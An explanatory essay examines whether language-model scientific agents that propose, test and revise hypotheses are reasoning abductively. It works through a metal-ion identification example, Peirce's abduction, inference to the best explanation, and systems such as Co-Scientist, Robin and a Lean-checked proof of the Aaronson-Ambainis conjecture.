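# Hypothesize-validate-refine loops as a test of abductive reasoning in language-model scientific agents

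## How language-model agents propose, check and revise hypotheses

Scientific agents are computer systems, built around a language model, that do some of the work of research. An agent proposes a hypothesis, checks it, revises it based on the result, and repeats the cycle. This cycle is called a hypothesize-validate-refine loop, or hypothesis loop. Developers have built these agents for chemistry, biology, materials science and machine learning. According to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), several have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed. The cycle also has the outward form of what philosophers call abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.

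A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time. In *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) compare prompting to programming in ordinary language. The prompt usually contains standing instructions about behaviour and format, followed by the user's request. Zhang and colleagues regard prompts alone as too unreliable for jobs that involve many steps or non-linguistic computations. Agents are meant to handle such jobs.

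An agent is a language model that acts through tools, receives the results and chooses its next step. A tool is any function, such as a literature search, a code interpreter or a pH meter, that the model can call by writing its name and inputs. The model produces only text, so a separate program, called the scaffold, has to find a request such as "heat the sample" in the output, pass it to the heater and return the reading. The scaffold also sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rule.

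*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as a loop around the model. The scaffold formats the prompt, routes each tool call, adds the observation to the conversation history and calls the model again until a stopping condition is met. The agent chooses each action based on its current state, written as a pair (P, h), where P is the task prompt and h is the history so far. If a result drops out of the history, or the model overlooks it, that result has no effect on the next action. Scaffolds also differ in what they ask the model to write. Under ReAct, a common design, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, whereas in structured tool calling the software extracts the tool's name and inputs from the output and runs the call.

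Researchers who want to know how an agent reached its answer mostly read the trace, the written record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results during a run. Traces can be long. In one of the chemistry tasks that Ríos-García and colleagues set, the agent wrote about 39 messages per run on average. But a trace doesn't directly show the model's computation. An agent generates a sentence like "this rules out lead" in the same way as any other string of tokens, and the sentence may or may not correspond to whatever in the network led to the next action.

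### An unknown metal ion

That chemistry task is a simulated wet laboratory in which the agent must identify the metal ions in a solution, using the procedure taught in introductory chemistry courses. The agent has 14 tools for actions such as adding reagents, running flame tests, centrifuging solids, pouring off liquid, applying heat and checking for colour changes. The simulation computes each observation from thermodynamic data instead of using scripted results. The sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less for later ones. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions with distinct chemistry, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike.

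A smaller problem of the same sort is enough to follow the loop from start to finish. An agent receives a colourless solution that contains a single unknown metal ion. It adds hydrochloric acid, and a white solid, or precipitate, settles out. Most metal chlorides dissolve in water. The familiar exceptions are the chlorides of silver, lead and mercury(I), a form of mercury whose atoms bond in pairs, and all of them are white. So the agent has three candidates, which two further tests can tell apart:

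| Ion | Hydrochloric acid | Precipitate in hot water | Precipitate in ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | White precipitate | Stays solid | Dissolves |
| Lead | White precipitate | Dissolves | Stays solid and white |
| Mercury(I) | White precipitate | Stays solid | Turns black |

Suppose the agent proposes that the ion is lead. The precipitate should then dissolve in hot water, so the agent separates the solid, adds water and heats it. The solid doesn't dissolve, so the agent rejects lead, which leaves silver and mercury(I).

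The agent now proposes silver. Silver chloride dissolves in ammonia because silver and ammonia form a soluble compound, so the agent expects a clear liquid. When it adds ammonia, the solid turns black instead. This counts against silver and points to mercury(I), because mercury(I) chloride blackens in ammonia as part of the mercury comes out as very fine black metal. The agent replaces silver with mercury(I), finds that it fits all three observations, and submits it as the answer.

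Researchers seldom start with a complete list of candidate hypotheses, and they often revise a hypothesis by rewriting it rather than discarding it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a system that makes this process visible by having its agent record every hypothesis in a registry, along with the agent's current estimate of the probability that it is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation step. It may declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. For example, one hypothesis starts at 0.35 and falls to 0.16, and the agent then declares it refuted.

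In that experiment, the agent investigated which crystal structure each compound in a family adopts, and why, under a fixed computer model of the forces between atoms. For one family, it proposed, at 0.50, an electronic effect that textbooks make plausible, and tests lowered this to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, about how well the paired metals complement each other chemically, and further tests lowered that to 0.18. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that the two refutations turned the search towards an exception that ended up in the agent's final rule. In a run on another family, the agent worked through sixteen hypotheses, some of them merged from several earlier ones. This process is much messier than the metal ion example, and probably closer to what scientists do.

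### From DENDRAL to present systems

The basic design dates from 1965, when Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the masses of a molecule's fragments. As Ríos-García and colleagues recount, DENDRAL generated candidate structures, matched each one against the spectrum and eliminated those that failed. It followed explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every inference. An agent built on a language model may follow the same steps, but its candidates come from statistical regularities that the model learned in training, so there is no explicit rule that shows why it proposed a particular candidate.

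Several recent systems run hypothesis loops on open research questions. Co-Scientist is a team of agents that generate, debate and rework hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced the system's publication in *Nature* and plans to open it to individual researchers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present The AI Scientist in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, also in *Nature*. It takes machine-learning research from idea to finished manuscript, and one of the three manuscripts that the team submitted to a conference workshop scored above the bar for acceptance. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposes drug candidates and analyses experiments that people carry out. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues describe it in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), and it was published in *Nature* in May 2026. Its successor, Kosmos,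 began as a system that ran for hours on a single question. By May 2026, according to *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026), it had become a persistent agent that writes its own code and is in use at several drug companies.

The teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both say that a researcher would always be in the loop. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the treatments the two systems suggested still need preclinical and clinical testing.

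### Where the verdict comes from

At every turn of the loop something has to settle whether the hypothesis passed. It makes a large difference what that something is.

A physical experiment can check an agent's hypothesis. The agent identifying an unknown ion, for example, has to account for the black precipitate that forms, however fluent its arguments. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where Eve, an older robot scientist that its developers have updated with language models and automated reasoning, recommends experiments on brewer's yeast and evaluates the outcomes with minimal human help. Robin's hypotheses were also tested experimentally, but people did the laboratory work. FutureHouse tested ten molecules that Robin had picked for their possible effect on retinal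 cells. Robin then analysed the data and proposed a second set, in which the best performer was ripasudil, a drug already used to treat glaucoma.

An agent can test its hypotheses in a simulation instead of the real world, usually at a fraction of the cost, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent discovered rules that describe how one computer model of atomic forces behaves. The researchers leave open whether real crystals follow the same rules.

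In mathematics and programming, another program can check the agent's work. Test software runs the agent's code and compares the output with the required one. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if each line follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Zitnik points out that when checking is almost free, a system can generate and score huge numbers of candidates, and such systems have improved mathematical bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical experiments, by contrast, are slow and expensive, and often give only partial information. But a program checks only what it was written to check. Code can run without errors and still carry out the wrong idea, and Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the common failures of The AI Scientist.

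Experiments, simulations and programs are external checks because their results don't depend on the agent's opinion of its own hypothesis. The alternative is for the model itself to judge. In Co-Scientist's "idea tournament", agents debate hypotheses in pairs, and the system ranks them by Elo rating, the method that ranks chess players by their wins and losses against each other. An earlier version of the system relied on these ratings to improve itself, so Google Research tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated responses were more often correct. This supports the ratings, although nobody yet knows the right answer for a new hypothesis. The model also doesn't rely only on its own judgment, since Google DeepMind reports that most of the system's computation goes into checking claims against scientific literature and data.

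The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer that scores the finished papers. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a major conference. On papers from 2025, which were too recent for the underlying model to have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. Guessing would give about 50%, and human reviewers in an earlier experiment also reached 66%. This score measures agreement with a committee about which papers to accept, and a committee can accept a paper whose hypothesis is false.

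Most working loops mix these sources, which is easy to overlook. In the unknown-ion example, the reaction produces the black solid, but the agent interprets the color as a sign of mercury(I). In the crystal experiments, a simulation calculates the energies, and the agent decides how they bear on its hypothesis.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of the agent's reports without seeing the code or papers it had cited in support. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and found support for 82.1% of those based on the literature. Of the statements that combined and interpreted the two, 57.9% held up. The percentages imply that this last group had only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, one would expect accuracy to drop when the system has to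 interpret its results.

The same difficulty arises with the metal ion, even though the chemistry there is not in dispute. An agent that submits mercury(I) may have ruled out lead after the hot-water test and silver after the ammonia test. Or it may have guessed mercury(I) when the white precipitate appeared, with a one-in-three chance of being right, and then ignored the results of the other tests. The simulated laboratory of Ríos-García and colleagues marks an answer right or wrong by comparing the submitted ions with the true ones, so both agents would get full marks. A correct answer alone therefore does not show that an agent reasoned abductively.

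## Abduction: proposing an explanation and accepting the best one

Philosophers use the word "abduction" for two things, so anyone who wants to know whether an agent reasoned abductively first has to say which one they mean. Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the term, meant the step in which an inquirer arrives at an explanation worth testing. Most philosophers today mean the step in which someone accepts an explanation because it is better than the alternatives, which they also call inference to the best explanation. Igor Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), describes Peirce's sense as concerned with generating hypotheses and the modern sense as concerned with justifying them. A scientist or an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

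Deduction, induction and abduction differ in how the premises support the conclusion. In deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If all lead chloride dissolves in hot water and this solid is lead chloride, then it will dissolve in hot water. Induction, as Douven uses the word, relies only on observed frequencies. If nine of the last ten bottles from this shelf contained lead, the next one probably does too. Abduction relies on explanation. A chemist who infers that a bottle contains lead because lead would explain a white precipitate is reasoning abductively, and could be wrong even if every premise is true.

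### Peirce's schema

In his early writings, the American logician Peirce (1839–1914) described abduction as a syllogism with its second premise and conclusion exchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* illustrates this with coloured balls from an urn, but the metal ion example also works. The original syllogism is a valid deduction: mercury(I) chloride turns black in ammonia, and this solid is mercury(I) chloride, so this solid will turn black in ammonia. The exchange produces a new argument: mercury(I) chloride turns black in ammonia, and this solid has turned black, so this solid is mercury(I) chloride. The new argument is invalid, since some other substance might turn black too, but its conclusion is a sensible guess.

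Peirce later decided that he had made too much of syllogisms. The philosopher Mousa Mohammadian, in *Abduction*, quotes him calling this a "capital error" in 1902. The version that philosophers now cite comes from a lecture Peirce gave at Harvard the following year, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903). It runs roughly like this:

> We observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

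The agent with the unknown ion adds hydrochloric acid and gets a white solid. Most metal chlorides dissolve, so the solid needs explaining. If the ion were lead, a white solid would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect lead. The same argument applies to silver and mercury(I). The bottle contains only one ion, so the agent cannot consistently believe all three conclusions, but it can suspect all three. Peirce claimed only that abduction gives reason for suspicion, and in the lecture he describes it as asserting its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally".

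Whether an observation is surprising depends on what the inquirer expected. In another 1903 lecture, preserved in a manuscript hosted by FromThePage (1903), Peirce explains that we learn nothing new from a phenomenon we expected, while a surprising one upsets our habits of thinking and makes us want an idea that would connect it with earlier experience. The black solid is surprising because the agent's hypothesis at that point, silver, predicted a clear liquid. Someone who had already hypothesized mercury(I) would have expected the solid.

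### Where the hypothesis comes from

Peirce called abduction the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the schema doesn't introduce one, because the hypothesis A already appears in its second line. An agent must already have mercury(I) as a candidate before it can consider that a black solid would be a matter of course if the ion were mercury(I). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* agrees with Frankfurt. Peirce recognized this himself, writing directly below the schema that nobody can conjecture A until its entire content is present in the premise.

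Frankfurt also considered and rejected the idea that abduction only filters hypotheses invented earlier, letting through those that deserve a test. He argued that infinitely many hypotheses would account for any given fact, so the filter would hardly narrow anything down. Douven replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it. "The ion is mercury(I) and the chemist is left-handed" entails the black solid whenever "the ion is mercury(I)" does, but the chemist's left-handedness does not help explain the solid. If "a matter of course" means satisfactorily explained by the hypothesis, perhaps only a handful of hypotheses pass. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce meant that. On either reading, the schema describes what to do with a hypothesis once someone has thought of it.

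Peirce explained in psychological terms how people think of hypotheses. In *The Three Cotary Propositions* (1903), he writes that the suggestion comes "like a flash", and that its elements were already in our minds but we had never dreamed of putting them together. He also believed people have an instinct for guessing well. A physicist who meets a strange result could attribute it to the planets, or to a magic word spoken by the dowager empress of China. There are trillions of such hypotheses, but Peirce claimed that the physicist gets close to the right one after a dozen guesses at most. As Mohammadian explains, the instinct is supposed to both produce hypotheses and exclude the silly ones. Peirce thought humans had needed it to survive.

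This names the ability without explaining it. In a 2008 paper on patterns of abduction, Gerhard Schurz suggests, more practically, that a pattern of abduction works as a search strategy, leading the inquirer to a promising conjecture in a reasonable time. For example, a chemist who sees a white chloride precipitate considers the few metals whose chlorides don't dissolve, rather than every metal in the periodic table. Her list may be incomplete, but some ways of searching are still better than others.

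Schurz and Lorenzo Magnani, another philosopher, distinguish selective from creative abduction. In selective abduction, the reasoner picks from existing hypotheses, as a doctor does when choosing among known diseases. In creative abduction, the reasoner comes up with something new, such as a concept or mechanism. The unknown-ion problem is selective because silver, lead and mercury are available to the agent as hypotheses from the start.

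Many scientific cases fall between selective and creative abduction. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus didn't follow the orbit Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen eighth planet was responsible, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Their hypothesis wasn't chosen from an existing list of candidates, but it relied on the familiar concept of a planet. If Peirce was right that a new hypothesis combines old elements, then selective and creative abduction differ only in degree.

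### Abduction as the first stage of inquiry

In Peirce's later work, abduction is the first of three stages. The inquirer proposes a hypothesis by abduction, draws predictions from it by deduction, and then runs experiments to see whether the predictions come true. Peirce calls this last stage induction, a wider use of the term than Douven's. If the predictions come true, the inquirer returns to deduction and draws more. If they fail, the inquirer returns to abduction and looks for a hypothesis that explains both the original surprise and the test results.

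This is very nearly a hypothesis loop. When the lead hypothesis fails the hot-water test, the agent starts again with two facts to explain. The silver hypothesis also fails, which leaves mercury(I) with three facts to explain. By Peirce's standards, however, the agent stopped early. It adopted mercury(I) because of the black solid, so the black solid can't also test that hypothesis. To reach the inductive stage, the agent would have to predict something it hadn't yet seen, for instance that a clean strip of copper dipped into the original solution will come out with a silvery coat of mercury.

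Peirce separated these stages strictly. In *MS 841 (1908)*, a manuscript hosted by FromThePage, he compares science to a bridge in which abduction, which he then called retroduction, lays every plank first. Deduction only spells out what the hypothesis means, and induction evaluates it. On this view, abduction is only one part of a hypothesis loop, and an agent's success at validating hypotheses is not evidence that it is good at abduction.

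For Peirce, the conclusion of an abduction is that a hypothesis deserves to be tried. The book chapter *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* quotes a 1901 text in which he writes that scientists may adopt a hypothesis only "on probation". Elsewhere he says that abduction "commits us to nothing". He thought that the choice of which hypothesis to try first should depend largely on how much money, time, thought and energy the test would take. He also favored hypotheses that are simple, broad in scope and easy to refute. According to Mohammadian, Peirce didn't take a high ranking on these criteria as a sign that a hypothesis was true. For example, the agent had no reason to think lead more likely than silver, but it did have a reason to test for lead first. If the solid survives the hot water test for lead, the agent can still use it in the ammonia test for silver, whereas a reaction with ammonia would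 change the solid.

Some philosophers dispute that abduction ends where testing begins. Peirce once landed at a port in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, surrounded by four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. He could think of nobody but the governor who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that the man was the governor. Francesco Bellucci and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen continue the story to illustrate the later stages of inquiry. Suppose governors of the province speak French. If someone addresses the man in French and he answers, this confirms the hypothesis by induction.

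*Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* objects that the answer fits the original schema as well as the canopy did. The man speaks French, which would be a matter of course if he were the governor, so there is reason to suspect that he is. The answer is no longer surprising, but the chapter argues that it doesn't need to be. When the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley tested whether sodium carries the first inward current of a nerve impulse, they had definite ideas by their third experiment about what they would see, but they still inferred the hypothesis from what it explained. If this is right, each successful test in a loop can prompt a new abduction, and abduction can confirm hypotheses as well as introduce them. The objection seems sound about the pattern of inference, but it doesn't affect Peirce's practical point that a newly proposed hypothesis has not yet passed any test.

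### Inference to the best explanation

Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in a 1965 paper. In his version, a reasoner starts from the premise that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and concludes that it is true. This is a much bolder conclusion than Peirce's. Harman expected that several hypotheses would usually fit the evidence, and held that the inference was warranted only if the reasoner could reject all the alternatives. As *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* notes, he spent only two sentences on how to do that. In them he suggested preferring a hypothesis that is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or that explains more, without saying what those terms mean or how to weigh one against another.

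It isn't obvious which hypotheses are rivals. In a later paper, *Competition for Evidential Support*, Harman calls this an unsolved problem and points out that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other. If the agent's sample may contain several ions, "it contains lead" and "it contains silver" could both be true. They still compete to explain the white precipitate, because once lead has explained it, there is less reason to suppose that silver is also present.

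Peter Lipton developed the idea in a book whose second edition (2004) is the usual reference. His favourite case is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna who wanted to know why more women died of childbed fever in one maternity ward than in another. Lipton emphasises that this question compares two wards, which rules out many explanations, including diet and a general epidemic, because those were the same in both. Background beliefs rule out others, such as astrology. The comparison and the background beliefs together make up Lipton's first filter, which leaves a short list of plausible candidates.

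The second filter is experiment. Women in the two wards gave birth in different positions, so Semmelweis changed the position in the first ward, and the death rate stayed the same. Medical students came to the first ward after dissecting corpses, so he had them disinfect their hands, and the rate fell to that of the second ward. If several candidates pass both filters, Lipton ranks them by "loveliness", which is how much understanding each would provide if it were true. He takes the loveliest explanation to be the most likely one. Mohammadian adds in a footnote that the historical Semmelweis was less careful and sometimes ignored available alternatives. The case is therefore better as an illustration of the method than as evidence that scientists follow it.

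Peirce and Lipton rank hypotheses by similar standards, but Peirce ranks untested hypotheses to decide which to test, while Lipton ranks the ones that have passed to decide which to believe. Many philosophers have nevertheless treated the two ideas as one. Harman wrote that inference to the best explanation "corresponds approximately" to what others had called abduction. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, traces the mistake through the work of Harman, Bas van Fraassen, Paul Thagard and Lipton, who either failed to cite Peirce or cited him incorrectly. McAuliffe doesn't think Peirce's abduction was even a forerunner of inference to the best explanation.

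Mohammadian finds this too strong, and argues that the modern idea is what remains of Peirce's after two changes in the philosophy of science. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the discovery of theories from their justification and left discovery to psychologists. Peirce's abduction was one of his first targets, and this change removed hypothesis generation from it. Philosophers also came to worry that several theories might fit all the evidence equally well, which gave them a reason to rank theories after testing. McAuliffe is right that the two terms don't mean the same thing, but Mohammadian's history helps explain why so many careful people thought they did.

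Philosophers sometimes distinguish weak abduction, which concludes that a hypothesis is worth pursuing, from strong abduction, which concludes that it is true or probably true. This distinction is independent of the one between selective and creative abduction. A doctor who orders a test for a known disease is making a weak, selective abduction, while treating the patient for that disease without a test would require a strong one. An agent's final answer can also be read as either weak or strong. If the agent submits mercury(I) and stops, it is treating mercury(I) as established, even if it wrote earlier that it only suspected it.

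### Explanation and probability

Many philosophers of science are Bayesians. They hold that belief comes in degrees, that these degrees should obey the laws of probability, and that a reasoner should use Bayes' rule to revise them on new evidence. Explanation has no explicit role in this account, but Lipton argued that it fits together with abduction. Applying Bayes' rule requires a starting probability for the hypothesis and an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Often nobody knows these numbers, and Lipton proposed that people set them by judging how good an explanation the hypothesis provides.

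Douven doubts that this advice amounts to much. Most Bayesians accept any starting probabilities that are consistent with each other. He imagines a neighbour who gives the best explanation a high starting probability for no reason, perhaps higher than Lipton's follower does, and asks what the neighbour should do differently, which is hard to say. A more modest reading treats explanation as a rule of thumb for people who would otherwise be guessing. Stathis Psillos has suggested dividing the work differently, using abduction to pick the candidates and Bayes' rule to test them. This is close to Peirce's view, and Psillos concedes that committed defenders of inference to the best explanation will want more.

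Van Fraassen thinks a hypothesis should get no extra probability for being the best explanation. Suppose that after some test Bayes' rule gives lead a probability of 0.5, silver 0.3 and mercury(I) 0.2. Someone who favors the best explanation might add a bonus of 0.1 to lead and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Lead rises to about 0.55, and the others fall to 0.27 and 0.18. Van Fraassen objects that any such rule is redundant if it matches Bayes' rule and open to a "Dutch book" if it doesn't. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person at the time but together lose money whatever happens. A bookmaker who knows about the bonus in advance can arrange one by trading with the person before and after the evidence comes in.

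Douven accepts that such rules depart from Bayes' rule but disagrees that following them is irrational. Someone who follows them could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but a rule might have other advantages that outweigh this. Work by Douven and others suggests that some rules with an explanatory bonus give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner, on average, than Bayes' rule does. He also reports experiments in which people's judgements departed from Bayes' rule in favour of better explanations, and the participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. However, Tania Lombrozo found that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations. A bonus for good explanations helps only if reasoners can recognise them, and how well they can do so depends on the subject matter.

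### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's better-known objection, from 1989, is that a person who infers the best explanation compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. If the truth isn't among them, the best one is merely "the best of a bad lot".

This can easily happen in the unknown-ion problem. Suppose the bottle contains thallium, a metal that introductory chemistry courses tend to leave out. Thallium(I) chloride and lead chloride are both white solids that barely dissolve in cold water, dissolve in hot water, and stay solid and white in ammonia. An agent choosing between silver, lead and mercury(I) would correctly judge lead to be the best of the three but misidentify the ion in the bottle.

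Philosophers have answered the objection in several ways. One proposal, which Douven traces to Lipton, adds a catch-all hypothesis, in this case "none of the three", so that the list is certain to contain a truth. But "none of the three" makes no prediction about hot water or ammonia, so it will never look like a good explanation, even when it is true. Lipton also proposed inferring the best explanation only if it is good enough. Nobody has said precisely how good that is, and the requirement wouldn't have helped with the thallium, since lead fits every result. Theo Kuipers instead weakens the conclusion. He infers only that the hypothesis that best explains the evidence is closer to the truth than the others on the list. This is safer, but it doesn't tell a chemist what is in the bottle.

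Lipton also had a more ambitious reply. Van Fraassen grants that scientists can rank the hypotheses they have, and doubts only that the true one is among them. Lipton argued that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably only if their background theories are at least roughly true, and that they arrived at those theories by choosing the best explanation on earlier occasions. So if they can rank reliably, the truth must have been among their hypotheses fairly often. This is a good argument about established sciences as a whole, but it gives much less reason for confidence in any single case. The agent, for example, misses the thallium even though everything it believes about silver, lead and mercury is true.

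The objection has far less force against Peirce, because someone who adopts a hypothesis for testing isn't yet claiming that it is true. An agent that kept testing the lead hypothesis might try a flame test, see the bright green flame of thallium, which lead does not produce, and have a new surprising fact to explain. But with a limited sample and an answer that already fits, the agent might well not run the flame test.

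The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave the worry a historical basis in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Van Fraassen had said that we have no reason to expect the truth to be on our list. Stanford argued that, for the most fundamental theories, we have a positive reason to expect that it isn't. Scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they had while failing to think of what Stanford calls unconceived alternatives, which the same evidence supported equally well and which later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for instance, explained inheritance by particles that every part of the body sheds and passes on to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

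Critics reply that science now has many more people and much better methods, so fewer alternatives escape notice than in Darwin's day. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants have also made scientists more conservative. It isn't clear who is right, and the answer may vary by field. But Stanford doesn't object to eliminating rival explanations where people can list the likely possibilities, as a mechanic can with a car that won't start. Chemists can usually do this when identifying an ion, thallium aside. Scientists often can't when explaining why a family of compounds crystallises as it does or what causes a disease, and those are the problems that developers most want agents to solve.

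### Four conditions for abductive reasoning

Between them, these accounts set four conditions. The reasoner forms the hypothesis because it would explain the observation, compares it with rivals, holds it tentatively, and revises it when new evidence calls for that. The accounts differ over which of the four they demand:

| Condition | Peirce | Inference to the best explanation | Bayesian readings |
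|---|---|---|---|
| Formed because it would explain the observation | Yes | It must explain the evidence, but its origin doesn't matter | No |
| Compared with rivals | Only to decide what to test first | Yes | Yes, because rivals share out the probability |
| Held tentatively | Yes | Not in Harman's version, which concludes that the hypothesis is true | Yes, as a degree of belief |
| Answers to new evidence | Yes, in the later stages of inquiry | Yes, because new evidence can change which explanation is best | Yes, by Bayes' rule |

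The condition about rivals is the most disputed. Peirce inferred that the man under the canopy was the governor without considering anybody else, and most people would still call that abduction. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* proposes distinguishing abduction from warranted abduction, and requiring that rivals be eliminated only for the warranted kind. Scientists differ in whether they have already ruled out rivals. When a colleague suggests that a rat found its way through a maze by following a scent, the experimenter may answer that someone cleaned the maze between trials, or may accept the point and run another experiment. The quality of a conclusion doesn't show which rivals the person had ruled out when they reached it.

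New evidence can undo an abduction without showing that any of its premises was false. In Douven's example, two friends, Tim and Harry, have fallen out badly. Someone sees them jogging together, and the best explanation is that they have made up. Then the observer learns that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. It is still true that they quarrelled and went jogging together, but it no longer follows that they are friends again. On every account in the table, a reasoner who then keeps the old conclusion without giving a reason is no longer reasoning abductively.

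An observer can check someone's notes for rival hypotheses and watch whether a failed prediction changes the person's mind. It is much harder to tell whether the person formed a hypothesis because it would explain the observation. They may have remembered the answer from a textbook and worked out afterwards what it explains, and the notes could look the same. Asking the person may not help either. Peirce thought that even a good scientist could give no exact reason for his best guesses, since, as Mohammadian puts it, the instinct behind them doesn't work by controlled reasoning.

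## What success in a loop shows about the reasoning behind it

Some researchers regard a hypothesis loop as abductive reasoning carried through to the end. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough*, call abduction inherently iterative, because reasoners propose hypotheses, validate them and refine them. On this view a successful loop is evidence of abduction, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

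1. The task calls for an explanation of some observations.
2. The agent found the right explanation by proposing hypotheses, checking them and revising them.
3. Therefore, the agent reasoned abductively.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if we also assume that the agent was very unlikely to succeed in this way without reasoning abductively. Anyone who assumes this is also reasoning abductively, because they take abductive reasoning to be the best explanation of the agent's success. They therefore have to compare it with other explanations, and there are at least three.

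### Three rival explanations of success

A program can propose hypotheses, check them and replace the ones that fail until it finds the right answer, all without reading the observations. For example, it could guess at random from a list of 1,000 possible answers, one of which is right, while a perfect checker marks each guess right or wrong. If each guess has probability *p* of being right, then *n* independent guesses include the right answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1/1,000 and 3,000 guesses, that is about 95%. The trace of a successful run would show a long series of refutations followed by a correct hypothesis.

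Real hypothesis spaces are much too large for random guessing to succeed. An agent that finds the answer among trillions of possibilities in three attempts must have some tendency to propose good answers, but that tendency may come from memory.

A language model asked why more women died of childbed fever in one of Semmelweis's wards than in the other may well answer that the medical students' hands were to blame, since many books discuss the case. It may even start by testing and rejecting birthing position as the cause, as the books do, and so produce a trace that looks like a careful investigation. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery with language models, calls this risk hypothesis leakage and notes that a model can answer correctly through memorization or random guessing.

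Abductive reasoning can rely on memory. A doctor who recognises measles remembers which diseases cause which symptoms but still has to work out which disease this patient has, and philosophers count this as selective abduction. The agent in the Semmelweis case instead remembers the answer itself.

An agent can also guess well and never revise its guess, like the one that settles on mercury(I) when the white precipitate appears and ignores the later tests. Peirce might still call this abduction if the agent proposed mercury(I) because it would explain the precipitate. But the agent doesn't show the ability to respond to evidence, which a loop seems to demonstrate.

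### When the origin of a result doesn't matter

Someone who only wants a correct answer may not care which of these explanations is true. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the research system of the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture says that if a low-degree polynomial takes bits as inputs, has values between 0 and 1, and varies appreciably, then flipping some single bit changes its value appreciably on average. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

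In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he didn't yet understand the proof but believed it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had read and understood it. He also didn't know how much the company's scaffold had contributed and how much the model had. His confidence was still reasonable, because the theorem would be true and the certificate valid even if the system had found the proof by shuffling symbols at random.

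An earlier human attempt shows why the certificate matters. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture in a 19-page paper. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson thought it looked very approachable and clear, though he hadn't yet studied it carefully. The proof turned out to be wrong.

A Lean certificate covers only the statement written in Lean, which may not be the advertised theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics results. According to Xena, about 38 of the Lean files don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany, though OpenAI had never claimed that they did. So someone has to read the Lean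 statement and check that the code compiles, but they don't have to know how the system came up with the proof.

When the checker is this strong, the loop around it can be simple. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs and running Lean matched these successes, though it cost more on the hardest problems. The proofs were credible because Lean had checked them, although the model was not guessing blindly.

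These examples also don't satisfy the argument's first premise, because the system had no observation to explain. Aaronson and Ambainis supplied the hypothesis, and the system had to derive it from accepted mathematics.

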